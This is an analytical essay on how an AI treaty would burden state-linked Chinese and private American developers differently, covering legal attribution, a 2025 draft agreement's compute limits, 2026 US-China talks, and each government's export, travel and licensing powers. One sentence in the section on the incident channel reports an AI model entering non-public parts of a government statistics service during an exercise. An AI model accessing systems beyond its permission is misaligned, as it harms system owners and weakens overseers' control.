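# Unequal effects of AI treaties on state-linked Chinese and private American developers

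## What an AI treaty would ask of China and the United States

An AI treaty is a binding agreement between states that limits or sets conditions on the development or release of advanced artificial intelligence. As of early December 2026, China and the United States have not concluded one, though they have started to discuss some of the subjects it would cover. Outside researchers have written draft texts specific enough to examine clause by clause. Most of these proposals focus on the two countries because most of the leading AI work happens there.

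An AI treaty would bind the states that join it, but the activity it would regulate happens mainly at frontier developers, the companies and institutes that train the most capable AI models of their time. The leading American ones are private developers, which belong to private investors and can refuse a government request and contest an order in independent courts. Many Chinese ones are state-linked developers, which the state can steer through ownership, party organisation, funding, law or pressure even when private shareholders hold the stock. A treaty could apply the same text to both countries, which lawyers call formal equality, even though the two governments have quite different relationships with their developers.

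### How a treaty between states reaches a company

International law has two ways of making a state answer for what a company does. One is attribution, the rules for when a company's conduct counts as the state's own. The International Law Commission, a group of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, set these rules out in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts rely on them heavily. Article 4 makes the state responsible for its national and provincial organs, such as ministries, armies, legislatures and courts. Article 5 adds bodies outside the government that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, when they are acting in that capacity. Article 8 covers anyone who acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

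The threshold for control is high. In 1986, in a case brought by Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had funded, trained and equipped the contra rebels. The court still declined to attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States, because the evidence did not show that Washington had effective control of the operations in which they occurred. State ownership of a company does not meet the threshold by itself either. Under the Commission's commentary, a state-owned company is considered separate from the state unless it exercises public powers or the state uses its stake to bring about the conduct at issue.

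The rules of attribution would make China responsible for fewer of its state-linked developers' actions than one might expect. If a Chinese ministry ordered a developer to carry out a forbidden training run, the run would count as China's act. If the developer's managers chose to do it themselves, a state fund's shareholding would probably not be enough to make China responsible. The American government would have to prove that the Chinese state had ordered the run, and it is badly placed to observe such orders. The same rules would make the United States responsible for a forbidden run that an American company carried out on the Pentagon's orders.

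Treaties fill this gap with the duty to ensure, an obligation on a state to see that people and companies under its jurisdiction follow a rule. For example, a state that sponsors a deep-sea mining company must ensure that the company complies with the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the tribunal that hears disputes under that convention, held that the state must do its utmost to secure compliance through legislation, supervision and enforcement, and must take stricter care where the activity is riskier. A state that has done all this is not liable if the company breaks the rules anyway. The Chamber also held that the responsibility falls equally on rich and poor sponsoring states.

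Under attribution, the training run itself is the state's breach, whereas a state with a duty to ensure compliance breaches it by failing to pass a law or carry out an inspection. The second route therefore turns attention to implementation, meaning the domestic laws, agencies and orders by which a state carries out a treaty duty. A state cannot use its constitution to excuse a failure of implementation, because the law of treaties does not accept internal law as a justification. Article 4 also counts legislatures and courts as organs of the state, so the United States could be in breach if Congress declined to pass a necessary statute or a judge blocked a necessary order, even if the president wanted to comply.

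### The 2025 draft agreement

The most detailed draft agreement available comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress toward AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not exist. It is far stricter than anything either country has proposed, but it spells out duties that most other proposals leave vague.

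The treaty's central limits apply to training, the computation that produces a model, and are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic.

| Size of training run | What the draft requires |
| --- | --- |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | The state bans it |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The state reports it in advance; inspectors approve and monitor it |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |

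The ban on further training starts lower, at 10²³ FLOP, for models that predate the agreement. Approval in the middle band requires the state to give the coalition's technical staff supervised access to all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors on site must also both agree in writing before the run begins.

The ceiling is low by the standards of 2025, and lower still by those of late 2026. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its R1 model, and that OpenAI used about 5 × 10²⁴ to train gpt-oss-120B. The draft would have prohibited both training runs.

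Verification, which means checking that each party keeps its obligations, would focus largely on chips. Within 120 days, each state would have to move every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s into facilities that it declares to the coalition. (The H100 is a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia; sixteen of them cost around $500,000 in 2025.) This threshold follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴, so a smaller hidden cluster could do little harm. Each state would also update its register of clusters every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and accept continuous on-site monitoring.

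Since better methods can make up for less computing power, the draft restricts research too. States would stop work on making general-purpose training much more efficient and on improving AI chips and how they are made. To catch evasion, inspectors could interview researchers, and whistleblowers could ignore non-disclosure agreements. A government could also request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours. But a challenge inspection needs consensus in an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory.

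These limits apply to developers regardless of who owns them. Each state promises "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to train above the ceiling, and it "prohibits and prevents" banned research by any such entity, which can be a ministry's laboratory, a listed company or a start-up. This is strong duty-to-ensure language. A tribunal might read "prevents" as a promise of best efforts, as the Seabed Chamber read its own text, or as a promise of results. Under the second reading, a single clandestine run would put the state in breach however hard its officials had tried to prevent it. The choice between these readings matters more to a government with less control over its companies.

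The draft explicitly requires each state to create or empower a domestic agency that stays in contact with researchers working near the prohibited areas and punishes violations. Each state must also pass or amend laws where the penalties require it. Scher and colleagues cite American precedents. Congress passed an implementing act in 1998, after the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, and amended the Clean Air Act after the country ratified the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances.

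Large data centres could keep their locations and owners if they accepted monitoring, so the draft does not require nationalisation, meaning government ownership or direct operation of a developer. It does amount to licensing, a rule that a company may not train or release a model without government permission, at least for runs in the middle band. The authors also suggest that the American government could collect chips through eminent domain, its constitutional power to take private property for public use with compensation. Their model for permanent oversight of a private business is nuclear power, where the American regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial plant.

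### Where the talks stand

Diplomacy between the two governments has produced much less than this. President Donald Trump made a state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. A Chinese assessment, Fudan University (2026), credited the meeting with bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for strategic dialogue. The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum at Stanford University, were less positive. The sociologist Junmin Wang saw no major breakthroughs in science and technology. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society thought the discussion of an AI safety protocol was worth watching. She attributed its momentum partly to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that the American company Anthropic had released to a limited group. By her account, Chinese officials first suspected hype or a pretext for shutting China out,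 but later worried that American firms might build powerful cyber tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese networks exposed. If she is right, one private company's release decision did much to put AI safety on the agenda of two governments.

Xi Jinping's return visit to Washington in September produced the first standing arrangements on AI, which each government announced in its own statement. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which describes a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents, but does not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the dialogue must not drift toward global governance. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*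 (ABC News, 2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry confirmed a mechanism for AI incidents and a further dialogue in November.

The two governments describe the agenda differently. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep humans in command. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary listed neither item. Neither government had explained who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. By 17 November they had announced no separate date for that month's session, and it is unclear whether the session took place.

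Even this modest channel would depend on private developers in the United States, because the American models belong to them. Bessent described it as a way for either government to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes mentions OpenAI's disclosure that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. If the two governments decided that such an event warranted an alert, Washington could send one only after the company had told it what happened.

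Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, and that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story based on that interview. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side had explained by 28 November how the understanding would work. It would in any case bind armed forces, which governments already command, and would not restrict commercial training. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December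 at the G20 summit in Miami.

None of these steps is a treaty, and none limits what a developer may train or release. Nor does the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026, a non-treaty document that both countries endorsed along with more than eighty other states and organisations. One binding treaty on AI exists, the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in September 2024. The United States has signed but not ratified it, so it is not bound, and China took no part in the negotiations. Even if both joined, the convention would constrain frontier developers very little. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that its risk provisions address AI systems in general, not the capabilities of general-purpose models. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that states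 carry out its principles through domestic law and can choose how to treat the private sector. That choice would let a government avoid most of the difficulty that a US-China treaty would have to face.

### Four kinds of unequal burden

People who call a treaty unequal often mean different things. A treaty's burden is unequal when the same duty affects the parties differently, and this inequality can take four forms.

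How much a country must change its law to carry out a treaty duty depends on what its existing law allows. If officials can already order a developer to stop a training run, the government has little to enact. Where a legislature must first create that power and courts must then uphold it, carrying out the same treaty article takes years, and the result is uncertain.

Exposure, the loss of secrets through reports and inspections, would be considerable under the 2025 draft. Inspectors would review training code and data, and the technical body would have to pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to both Washington and Beijing. A company would worry about its trade secrets, and if it shares buildings or staff with a military project, the government would also worry about military secrets.

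Compliance differs when one side's developers obey the treaty and the other side's do not, either because their government cannot make them or because it does not try. The complying side then bears the restriction alone. Legal change and, to some extent, exposure can be estimated from the treaty's text and each country's laws. Compliance is the hardest of the four to judge in advance because it depends on conduct that a government may want to hide.

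Economic loss is the revenue, investment and market value that the duty destroys. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They list these alongside the risk of leaking sensitive information and giving up America's technological lead.

These burdens may fall on different countries. One state might have almost no law to change but a great deal to hide, while the reverse is true of the other, and there is no common unit for adding the two burdens together. A claim that a treaty favours China or the United States is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which burden it refers to.

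### Structure and capability

Unequal burdens have two causes. One is domestic structure, meaning constitutions, courts, ownership, and the reach of the ruling party. The other is capability, or one side's lead in chips and models. If China and the United States had the same chips and equally good models, Congress would still have to legislate and American developers could still sue, so those burdens come from structure. The burden of giving up a lead would disappear, so it comes from capability.

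Whoever is ahead usually gives up more under a ceiling on training. The limits in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, one of the draft's precedents, forced the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. The size of the American lead today depends on what one measures. Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. Bessent said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" on chips, though he was defending American export restrictions at the time. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence is the H200, which Bessent called second-tier. AsiaOne reports that the Commerce Department tightened access again that month, including to chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres.

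The draft's chip clauses would give China access to AI chips but take away much of its chance of independence from foreign suppliers. Sales of AI chips between members would carry a presumption of approval, so China could expect to buy hardware that the United States now withholds. But sales of chipmaking equipment would need consensus in the Executive Council, where the United States has a veto, and the research ban would stop China from developing better chips of its own. It is hard to say whether this is a good bargain for China. Lee, writing in DigiChina's forum, describes a split among Chinese officials over a smaller version of the same choice: AI firms want H200s because domestic chips offer no real substitute for some work, while security officials fear dependence on American technology.

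Some burdens stem from both capability and structure. An American developer may have more to lose from inspection because its methods are better, while a state-linked developer may have more to lose because government secrets sit near its servers. Negotiators can reduce an inequality of capability by moving a threshold or phasing in a limit. Structural inequality calls for changes in domestic law, or for procedures such as managed access, which is inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. The 2025 draft already allows lighter physical inspection at facilities that are sensitive for national security, but it acknowledges that such exceptions could damage the agreement if parties came to see them as unfair.

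What would each country have to do to carry out the same treaty duty? Would doing so push the United States toward tighter state control of AI? And would equal duties be unequal in practice?

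## How developers are tied to government in each country

Ownership explains less than one might expect about what each government can already make its developers do.

### Who owns the developers

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, took no outside money until 2026. In June it raised about 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 400 billion yuan ($59 billion). Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about 20 billion yuan himself, although there had been speculation that a state semiconductor fund would lead the round. The Chinese portal ifeng's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which summarises The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, reports that the other investors had to invest through an entity that Liang holds, give up their votes, and keep their shares for five years unless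 DeepSeek listed sooner. Only the national AI development fund, a state body that put in 1 billion yuan, was exempt from these terms.

The state's share grew in the second round in October, when DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan and state investors supplied about 27% of it, compared with 2% of the first round. They included China Mobile, China Telecom and the insurer China Life. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, which draws on company registration records, puts the combined stake of all second-round investors at 17.3%. If state investors received shares in proportion to their money, they now own roughly 5% of DeepSeek (27% of 17.3%, plus a small stake from the first round). The voting terms of the second round are unclear, but a stake of this size would not normally give an investor control of a company.

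The Chinese government restricted foreign travel by some DeepSeek staff before it owned any of the company. In May, a month before DeepSeek's first funding round closed, Bloomberg reported that people doing advanced AI work at private firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba needed official approval to travel abroad. According to the story, which ThePrint carried as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), state-owned enterprises have long held their senior executives' passports, but extending such limits to private firms is unusual.

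The other large Chinese developers have different owners. Alibaba trades on the New York and Hong Kong exchanges. ByteDance has long said that global institutional investors hold about 60% of its shares, with the rest split between its founders and employees. The state has small stakes in subsidiaries of both companies. Since 2021 a state-backed entity has held 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, with the right to name one of its three directors, and the state has had a similar holding in an Alibaba media subsidiary since 2023. These "golden shares" place officials close to decisions about online content.

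Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has the strongest state roots of the four. It grew out of Tsinghua University, a state institution, and raised money from city government funds before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. Jiang puts its market value in June at about $95 billion, well above DeepSeek's valuation at the time.

The Communist Party has a separate channel into companies through its workplace branches. Its constitution calls for a branch in any workplace with three or more party members, and China's Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for the branch's activities. In a state-owned enterprise, the party committee takes part in major business decisions. In a private company, the constitution gives the branch the weaker role of guiding the firm and supervising its compliance with the law. A branch at ByteDance or DeepSeek can pass on party instructions and report back,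 but its existence alone does not show that the party decides which models the company trains.

Private shareholders own the leading American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Large technology companies are among the most important owners. Google's parent company owns DeepMind outright, and Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. The federal government influences these companies by regulating them and buying from them.

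### What Beijing can order

Since August 2023, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has required companies to register generative AI services that could influence public opinion before offering them to the public. Registration requires a security assessment, much of which concerns political content. The rules do not apply to a model that a company trains and keeps for its own research. They give the regulator control over release inside China but very little over training.

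Officials have since discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, some of them unreleased. The commerce ministry led meetings about this in June and early July 2026 with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story based on unnamed sources, reports that officials also raised two tougher ideas: making the leak of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law, and restricting who may fund AI start-ups. Chinese legal experts had already discussed a tiered system at a roundtable in May. Simple open-source tools would need only a filing, while more advanced ones would need a security review. Developers would be barred from publishing the most sensitive models or allowed to offer them only in China.

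A milder proposal followed on 16 October, when the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the outright bans include large models trained on the country's most sensitive data and AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. For other large models, the draft sets thresholds of training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or capability in the world's top ten. ChinaTechNews.com's *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) takes these thresholds from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster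 CCTV.

China's commerce ministry counts a transfer as an export if the restricted technology itself moves from China to another country, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua.

| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment in the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Through an app, website or programming interface (API), with the model on the company's servers | Not a technology export |
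| As an open-source release | Automatic licence |
| Installed abroad on the developer's own cloud | Export, but eligible for an automatic licence |
| Installed abroad in other ways | Export that generally needs a licence |

These controls are not final. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), another Reuters story, gives 15 November as the end of public consultation, and there is no sign of a final catalogue as of early December. But since 16 October, exporters have had to register certain transfers while the rules are pending. On 22 October, the CCTV-affiliated account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, had completed registration and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company immediately confirmed this to Reuters. If the announcement is accurate, the ministries cleared two leading developers within a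 week, which suggests that for now they are more interested in tracking transfers than in blocking them.

The Chinese draft could still matter for a treaty, because officials applying its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to learn how much computation a developer used, which a treaty ceiling would also limit. But the threshold is a hundred times the ceiling in the 2025 draft agreement, and it applies to exports. A company could train a model above it, use the model in China and sell access to it abroad without an export licence.

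### The Manus order

Chinese officials used much blunter powers in the case of Manus. The start-up, which grew out of Beijing-registered companies, released a popular AI agent in March 2025 and moved its headquarters to Singapore, where foreign capital is easier to raise. In December Meta announced that it was buying the company for about $2 billion. Meta promised that no Chinese ownership would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China.

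In January 2026, China opened an investigation into Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus. On 27 April, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, ordered the parties to withdraw from the deal. The order came in a one-line statement from the commission's office for security review of foreign investment (Chan, Leung and Chan, 2026, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*). It did not name Meta or give reasons. By then Manus's website already described the company as part of Meta, so the commission was undoing an American company's completed purchase of a Singapore-based firm.

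China's block on Meta's purchase of Manus succeeded. Stanciuc (2026), in *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block*, reports that Meta did not contest the decision and that Manus told users in August it would soon be independent again. Manus also said that legal requirements forced it to delete some user data created since 29 December 2025, and gave customers twelve days to save their work. During the investigation, the authorities had barred two of the company's co-founders from leaving China, according to the Financial Times. The travel ban probably gave Beijing more leverage than any provision of company law, since Beijing could not easily act against the buyer or the Singapore parent.

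### What Washington ordered in June 2026

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that invites developers to submit advanced models for up to 30 days of classified government testing before wider release. According to the Brennan Center's critical analysis, *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the process is voluntary, and the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency run it. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". On paper, a developer could decline to take part, or release a model over the testers' objections.

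Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a different power. Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that no foreign person inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models without a government licence. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply and that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all users.

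The legal basis was weak. Lutnick invoked export regulations, saying that foreign military intelligence might use the models. His letter did not mention research on Fable 5's ability to find software flaws, though officials had reportedly acted after Amazon's chief executive told them about it. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, argued that a user who reaches a model through a chat window or an API does not receive an export. China's commerce ministry also left API access out of its draft in October. On this point, the American government claimed more control over foreign use of a private company's models than the Chinese government has proposed over its own developers' models.

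On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI previewed its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners instead of releasing it as widely as it had planned. It had already told officials who the partners were. OpenAI complied but objected that this kind of government access process should not "become the long-term default", as quoted in Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

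The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats these steps as licensing without a statute. The Center is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but the order of events supports much of its case, because OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a competitor. The administration reportedly completed the testing framework in August and refused to publish it. This happened without a treaty, which matters for any claim that a treaty would be what expands American control.

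These measures concern who may use a model, buy the company or take the technology abroad. Neither government has used them to limit training, so the central duty in the 2025 draft agreement, a ceiling on training runs, would require both countries to do something new.

### Refusing and suing

Anthropic has shown that an American developer can refuse the government and win in court, at least for a time. In February 2026 it refused to drop contract terms that limited the Pentagon's use of its Claude models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk". A federal judge ruled that this was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center. The administration was still fighting the case in late summer.

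That ruling concerned retaliation against a company over a contract, so it is fairly weak evidence of how a court would treat a treaty duty. A judge would view a training limit quite differently if it applied equally to every developer under a statute from Congress.

The Commerce letter better shows how quickly the American government can act. Anthropic obeyed it within hours and had not challenged it in court by 17 June. By early July the department had lifted the controls on Fable after the company added safeguards, although Mythos was still available only to approved American organisations. The right to sue did not keep the models online, and the company got Fable back by satisfying officials. The government can therefore stop a release quickly under existing powers, but an order with a weak legal basis may not last for the years that a treaty needs.

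Companies have fewer ways to challenge government decisions under Chinese law. They can sue agencies in Chinese courts over some decisions, but the Foreign Investment Law of 2019 makes security review decisions final, so Meta and Manus had little to gain from suing over the April order. There appears to be no public case of a Chinese developer suing over any of the 2026 measures.

Companies can still bargain before the rules are set. Two lawyers from the Beijing firm Dacheng who took part in consultations on the export catalogue told the CCTV-affiliated account that officials changed some of the AI controls after a first draft, and that the published version reflects many of the companies' concerns. A state-affiliated outlet has an interest in presenting the process this way, but what the lawyers described fits the gap between the restrictions that officials discussed in July and the exemptions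 they published in October. Officials may instead have granted the exemptions because they wanted Chinese models to keep spreading abroad.

### Leaving the country

Chinese developers have lost much of their ability to leave China since the Manus sale. In May, Bloomberg reported on a list of founders, researchers and executives who need approval to travel. Agencies choose them for their importance to the country as well as their seniority or employer. The list grew in September. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) relays another Bloomberg report that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need permission too, even for short trips.

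Since 15 September, Article 4 of the State Council's new exit regulations has allowed the commerce ministry and other central departments to stop citizens from leaving China if they break export control or technology trade rules in ways that "may endanger national industrial security or technological security" (translation by Sinocism, a newsletter on China). Song and Guan, of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, stress that there must be a violation and that a person's job or employer is not sufficient grounds. The authorities must also give written notice of the facts and the available remedies, except in matters of national security or criminal investigation.

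That exception could cover many AI cases. The regulation also sets no fixed term for this type of ban. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, pointed out in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that outsiders will learn how far the power extends only once officials use it. The list Bloomberg described does not depend on a violation, so it seems to operate separately from the published rule and without its safeguards.

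Chinese developers have less scope to loosen their ties to the state through funding or corporate structure than they did in 2025. The Jerusalem Post reports that rules from June 2026 allow the State Council to review overseas investments and asset transfers for security, order investors to dispose of shares, and fine those who do not comply. The Straits Times reports that the authorities were also investigating whether other AI start-ups that had moved abroad had breached export control law.

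The American measures of June 2026 did not restrict where citizens could travel. If a treaty banned large training runs, some American researchers and investors would have good reason to move to a country that had not joined, and the government would need other tools to discourage them, such as chip controls. China can already stop its people from leaving. Its travel controls would also make verification harder, because a researcher who needs the state's permission for personal travel is unlikely to speak freely to foreign inspectors.

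### Who else has a voice

Yaqiu Wang, a human rights researcher, argues in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Lawfare, 2026) that Washington will negotiate while "carrying the pressures of a contested democratic debate", whereas Beijing will have a more unified position. She describes American AI policy as the product of open conflict between the federal government, courts, companies, researchers, journalists, campaign groups and local communities. In China, she writes, the state sets the direction. Experts can advise within limits and citizens can complain online, but neither group can organise enough pressure to force the government to respond.

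Wang does not think this unity reflects public consent. In a KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69% of Chinese respondents thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. She attributes part of the lack of open dissent in China to censorship and the destruction of independent groups. When Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, warned about a national digital identity scheme, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. Company founders have learned caution from cases such as those of Manus and Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, who withdrew from public view after criticising financial regulators.

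Her account of public pressure is convincing, and it matters for how a treaty is implemented. American companies and campaigners would fight over a signed treaty in Congress and the courts, and a Chinese leader would face nothing comparable. This may help American negotiators somewhat, since they can credibly refuse a term by saying the Senate would reject it.

The contrast is less sharp inside each government. Chinese ministries disagree with one another, and the consultation on the export catalogue suggests that large developers have some private influence. Some of the most effective American pressure has also been private. The Brennan Center cites media reports that David Sacks, an investor who had left his White House role as AI adviser in March, helped persuade Trump to delay the June order. Sacks dropped his opposition after the review window was cut from 90 days to 30. There was also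 no public debate over the tip from Amazon's chief executive that preceded the Commerce letter.

### State-linked and private as matters of degree

AI developers do not divide neatly into Chinese arms of the state and independent American companies. DeepSeek's founder has kept control through two very large funding rounds, and by ownership the company resembles an American start-up more than it does China Mobile. Yet some of its staff need permission to go abroad, as managers at a state enterprise might. Z.ai has taken more public money relative to its size at the time, and ByteDance has many foreign shareholders, but both attended the commerce ministry's meetings in July. The Chinese state's hold on these companies comes mainly from law and from its power over individuals, which a list of shareholders would not show.

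Manus had moved further from the state than any of these companies, with a Singapore parent and, for a few months, an American owner. Beijing could still force it to reverse course because some of its people and much of its technology had come from China. A treaty that defined state-linked developers by shareholding or place of incorporation would not have included Manus.

American developers also differ in how close they are to the government. OpenAI signed a contract to provide AI on classified Pentagon systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic over Anthropic's negotiations for such work. A company that sells to the military and needs official goodwill for its next release can legally refuse a request, but it may lose sales or that goodwill if it does. Anthropic refused, and a judge had already ruled in its favour when the Commerce Department's letter arrived. Some observers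 wondered whether the earlier dispute had contributed to the letter, which the administration's allies denied.

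## The argument that a treaty would bind American firms and not Chinese ones

Some American opponents of an AI treaty argue that the United States and China would both sign it but only the United States would obey it. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) makes this case most directly. Michaela Dodge is a research scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the paper's middle section, a survey of the state of AI, but the argument about treaties appears in the parts they wrote themselves.

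### The argument step by step

The case has four steps:

1. American courts and agencies enforce treaties on companies. Dodge and Hochberg expect American developers to obey any limit, "more or less", because the rule of law stands behind it.
2. The Chinese party-state can excuse its own developers. Where the ruling party stands above the law, politics decides whether a company must follow a rule, and they expect party members to make sure that Chinese companies do not.
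3. Outsiders could not detect the difference, because developers keep their models and methods secret.
4. The honest party therefore holds itself back alone while the other moves ahead.

Dodge and Hochberg cite trade as evidence of China's intentions. They say Beijing has taken the benefits of trade agreements, such as access to foreign markets, while using its national power to stop its partners from enforcing the obligations. They also argue that a country that obeys a treaty loses knowledge. During the Cold War, in their account, arms control limited what the United States could learn about the weapons it covered, while a cheating adversary went on learning. This argument applies to the 2025 draft agreement, which bans research as well as large training runs. American researchers would stop studying more efficient training methods, and if a secret Chinese team carried on, it would learn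 things the Americans might not recognise.

The free-market think tank R Street reaches a similar conclusion in *AI Dialogue with China*, published in May 2026 shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing, but its argument doesn't rely on China's political system. R Street argues that when compliance is hard to verify and defection is easy, a treaty constrains the party that honours it and gives the other an edge. It supports talking to China but opposes any binding agreement. McBride and Thierer (2025) are blunter in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, writing that such agreements "will never bind illiberal nations".

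The argument is strongest as a claim about how many people could expose a breach. An American developer that secretly broke a law implementing the treaty would have to hide it from prosecutors, journalists, rivals and its own employees. A Chinese developer with official approval would have to hide a breach from far fewer people. This version of the argument does not assume that American executives are more honest than Chinese ones.

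### What the precedents show

Both papers rely on history, and the cases they choose say less about courts and private ownership than one might expect.

The Versailles Treaty of 1919 limited Germany's armed forces. Dodge and Hochberg note that the other powers knew about German violations but lacked the political will to punish them. For most of the time it was violating the treaty, Germany was a parliamentary democracy with courts and private arms makers. In 1931 its highest court helped conceal the breach by convicting the editor Carl von Ossietzky of betraying military secrets, because his magazine had reported on the country's hidden air force.

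Soviet nuclear arms control fits the argument better. Dodge and Hochberg say Moscow had a very poor record of compliance, while America's institutions ruled out cheating. The Soviet Union was a closed party-state, as China is. But the American companies that built missiles sold them to one customer, the government, which could comply by ordering fewer. An AI treaty would have to restrain companies with many customers.

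R Street uses the Washington Naval Treaty as its example of a country openly leaving a treaty. Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934, after the other parties had spent years planning their fleets around the treaty's limits. That kind of exit has little to do with a country's domestic structure, since any government can give notice and leave. Congress, as well as the treaty, held back American naval shipbuilding, since it did not authorise the navy to build up to its full treaty limits until 1934.

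R Street cites the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as an example of a treaty breached in secret. The Soviet Union signed it and then built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. This is probably the best precedent for the argument, because a closed state hid the work of tens of thousands of people. But the United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, so the convention did not cause the American programme to end. American institutions did not prevent all cheating either. The CIA kept a small stock of shellfish toxin that President Nixon had ordered destroyed, which a Senate committee exposed in 1975.

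The comparison supports the claim that closed states keep secrets longer, but it does not show that American institutions make a breach impossible. Also, none of the four treaties required a government to restrain a commercial industry as large as AI.

### American companies can resist

A treaty limit on training would probably need a statute, which American companies could fight in Congress and then in court. McBride and Thierer, although they oppose treaties, provide some of the better evidence that American compliance is not automatic. They report that companies refused to give the first AI safety institutes, the government bodies set up to test models, early access to their technology. They also expect the First Amendment's protection of free speech to obstruct limits on what AI systems can do.

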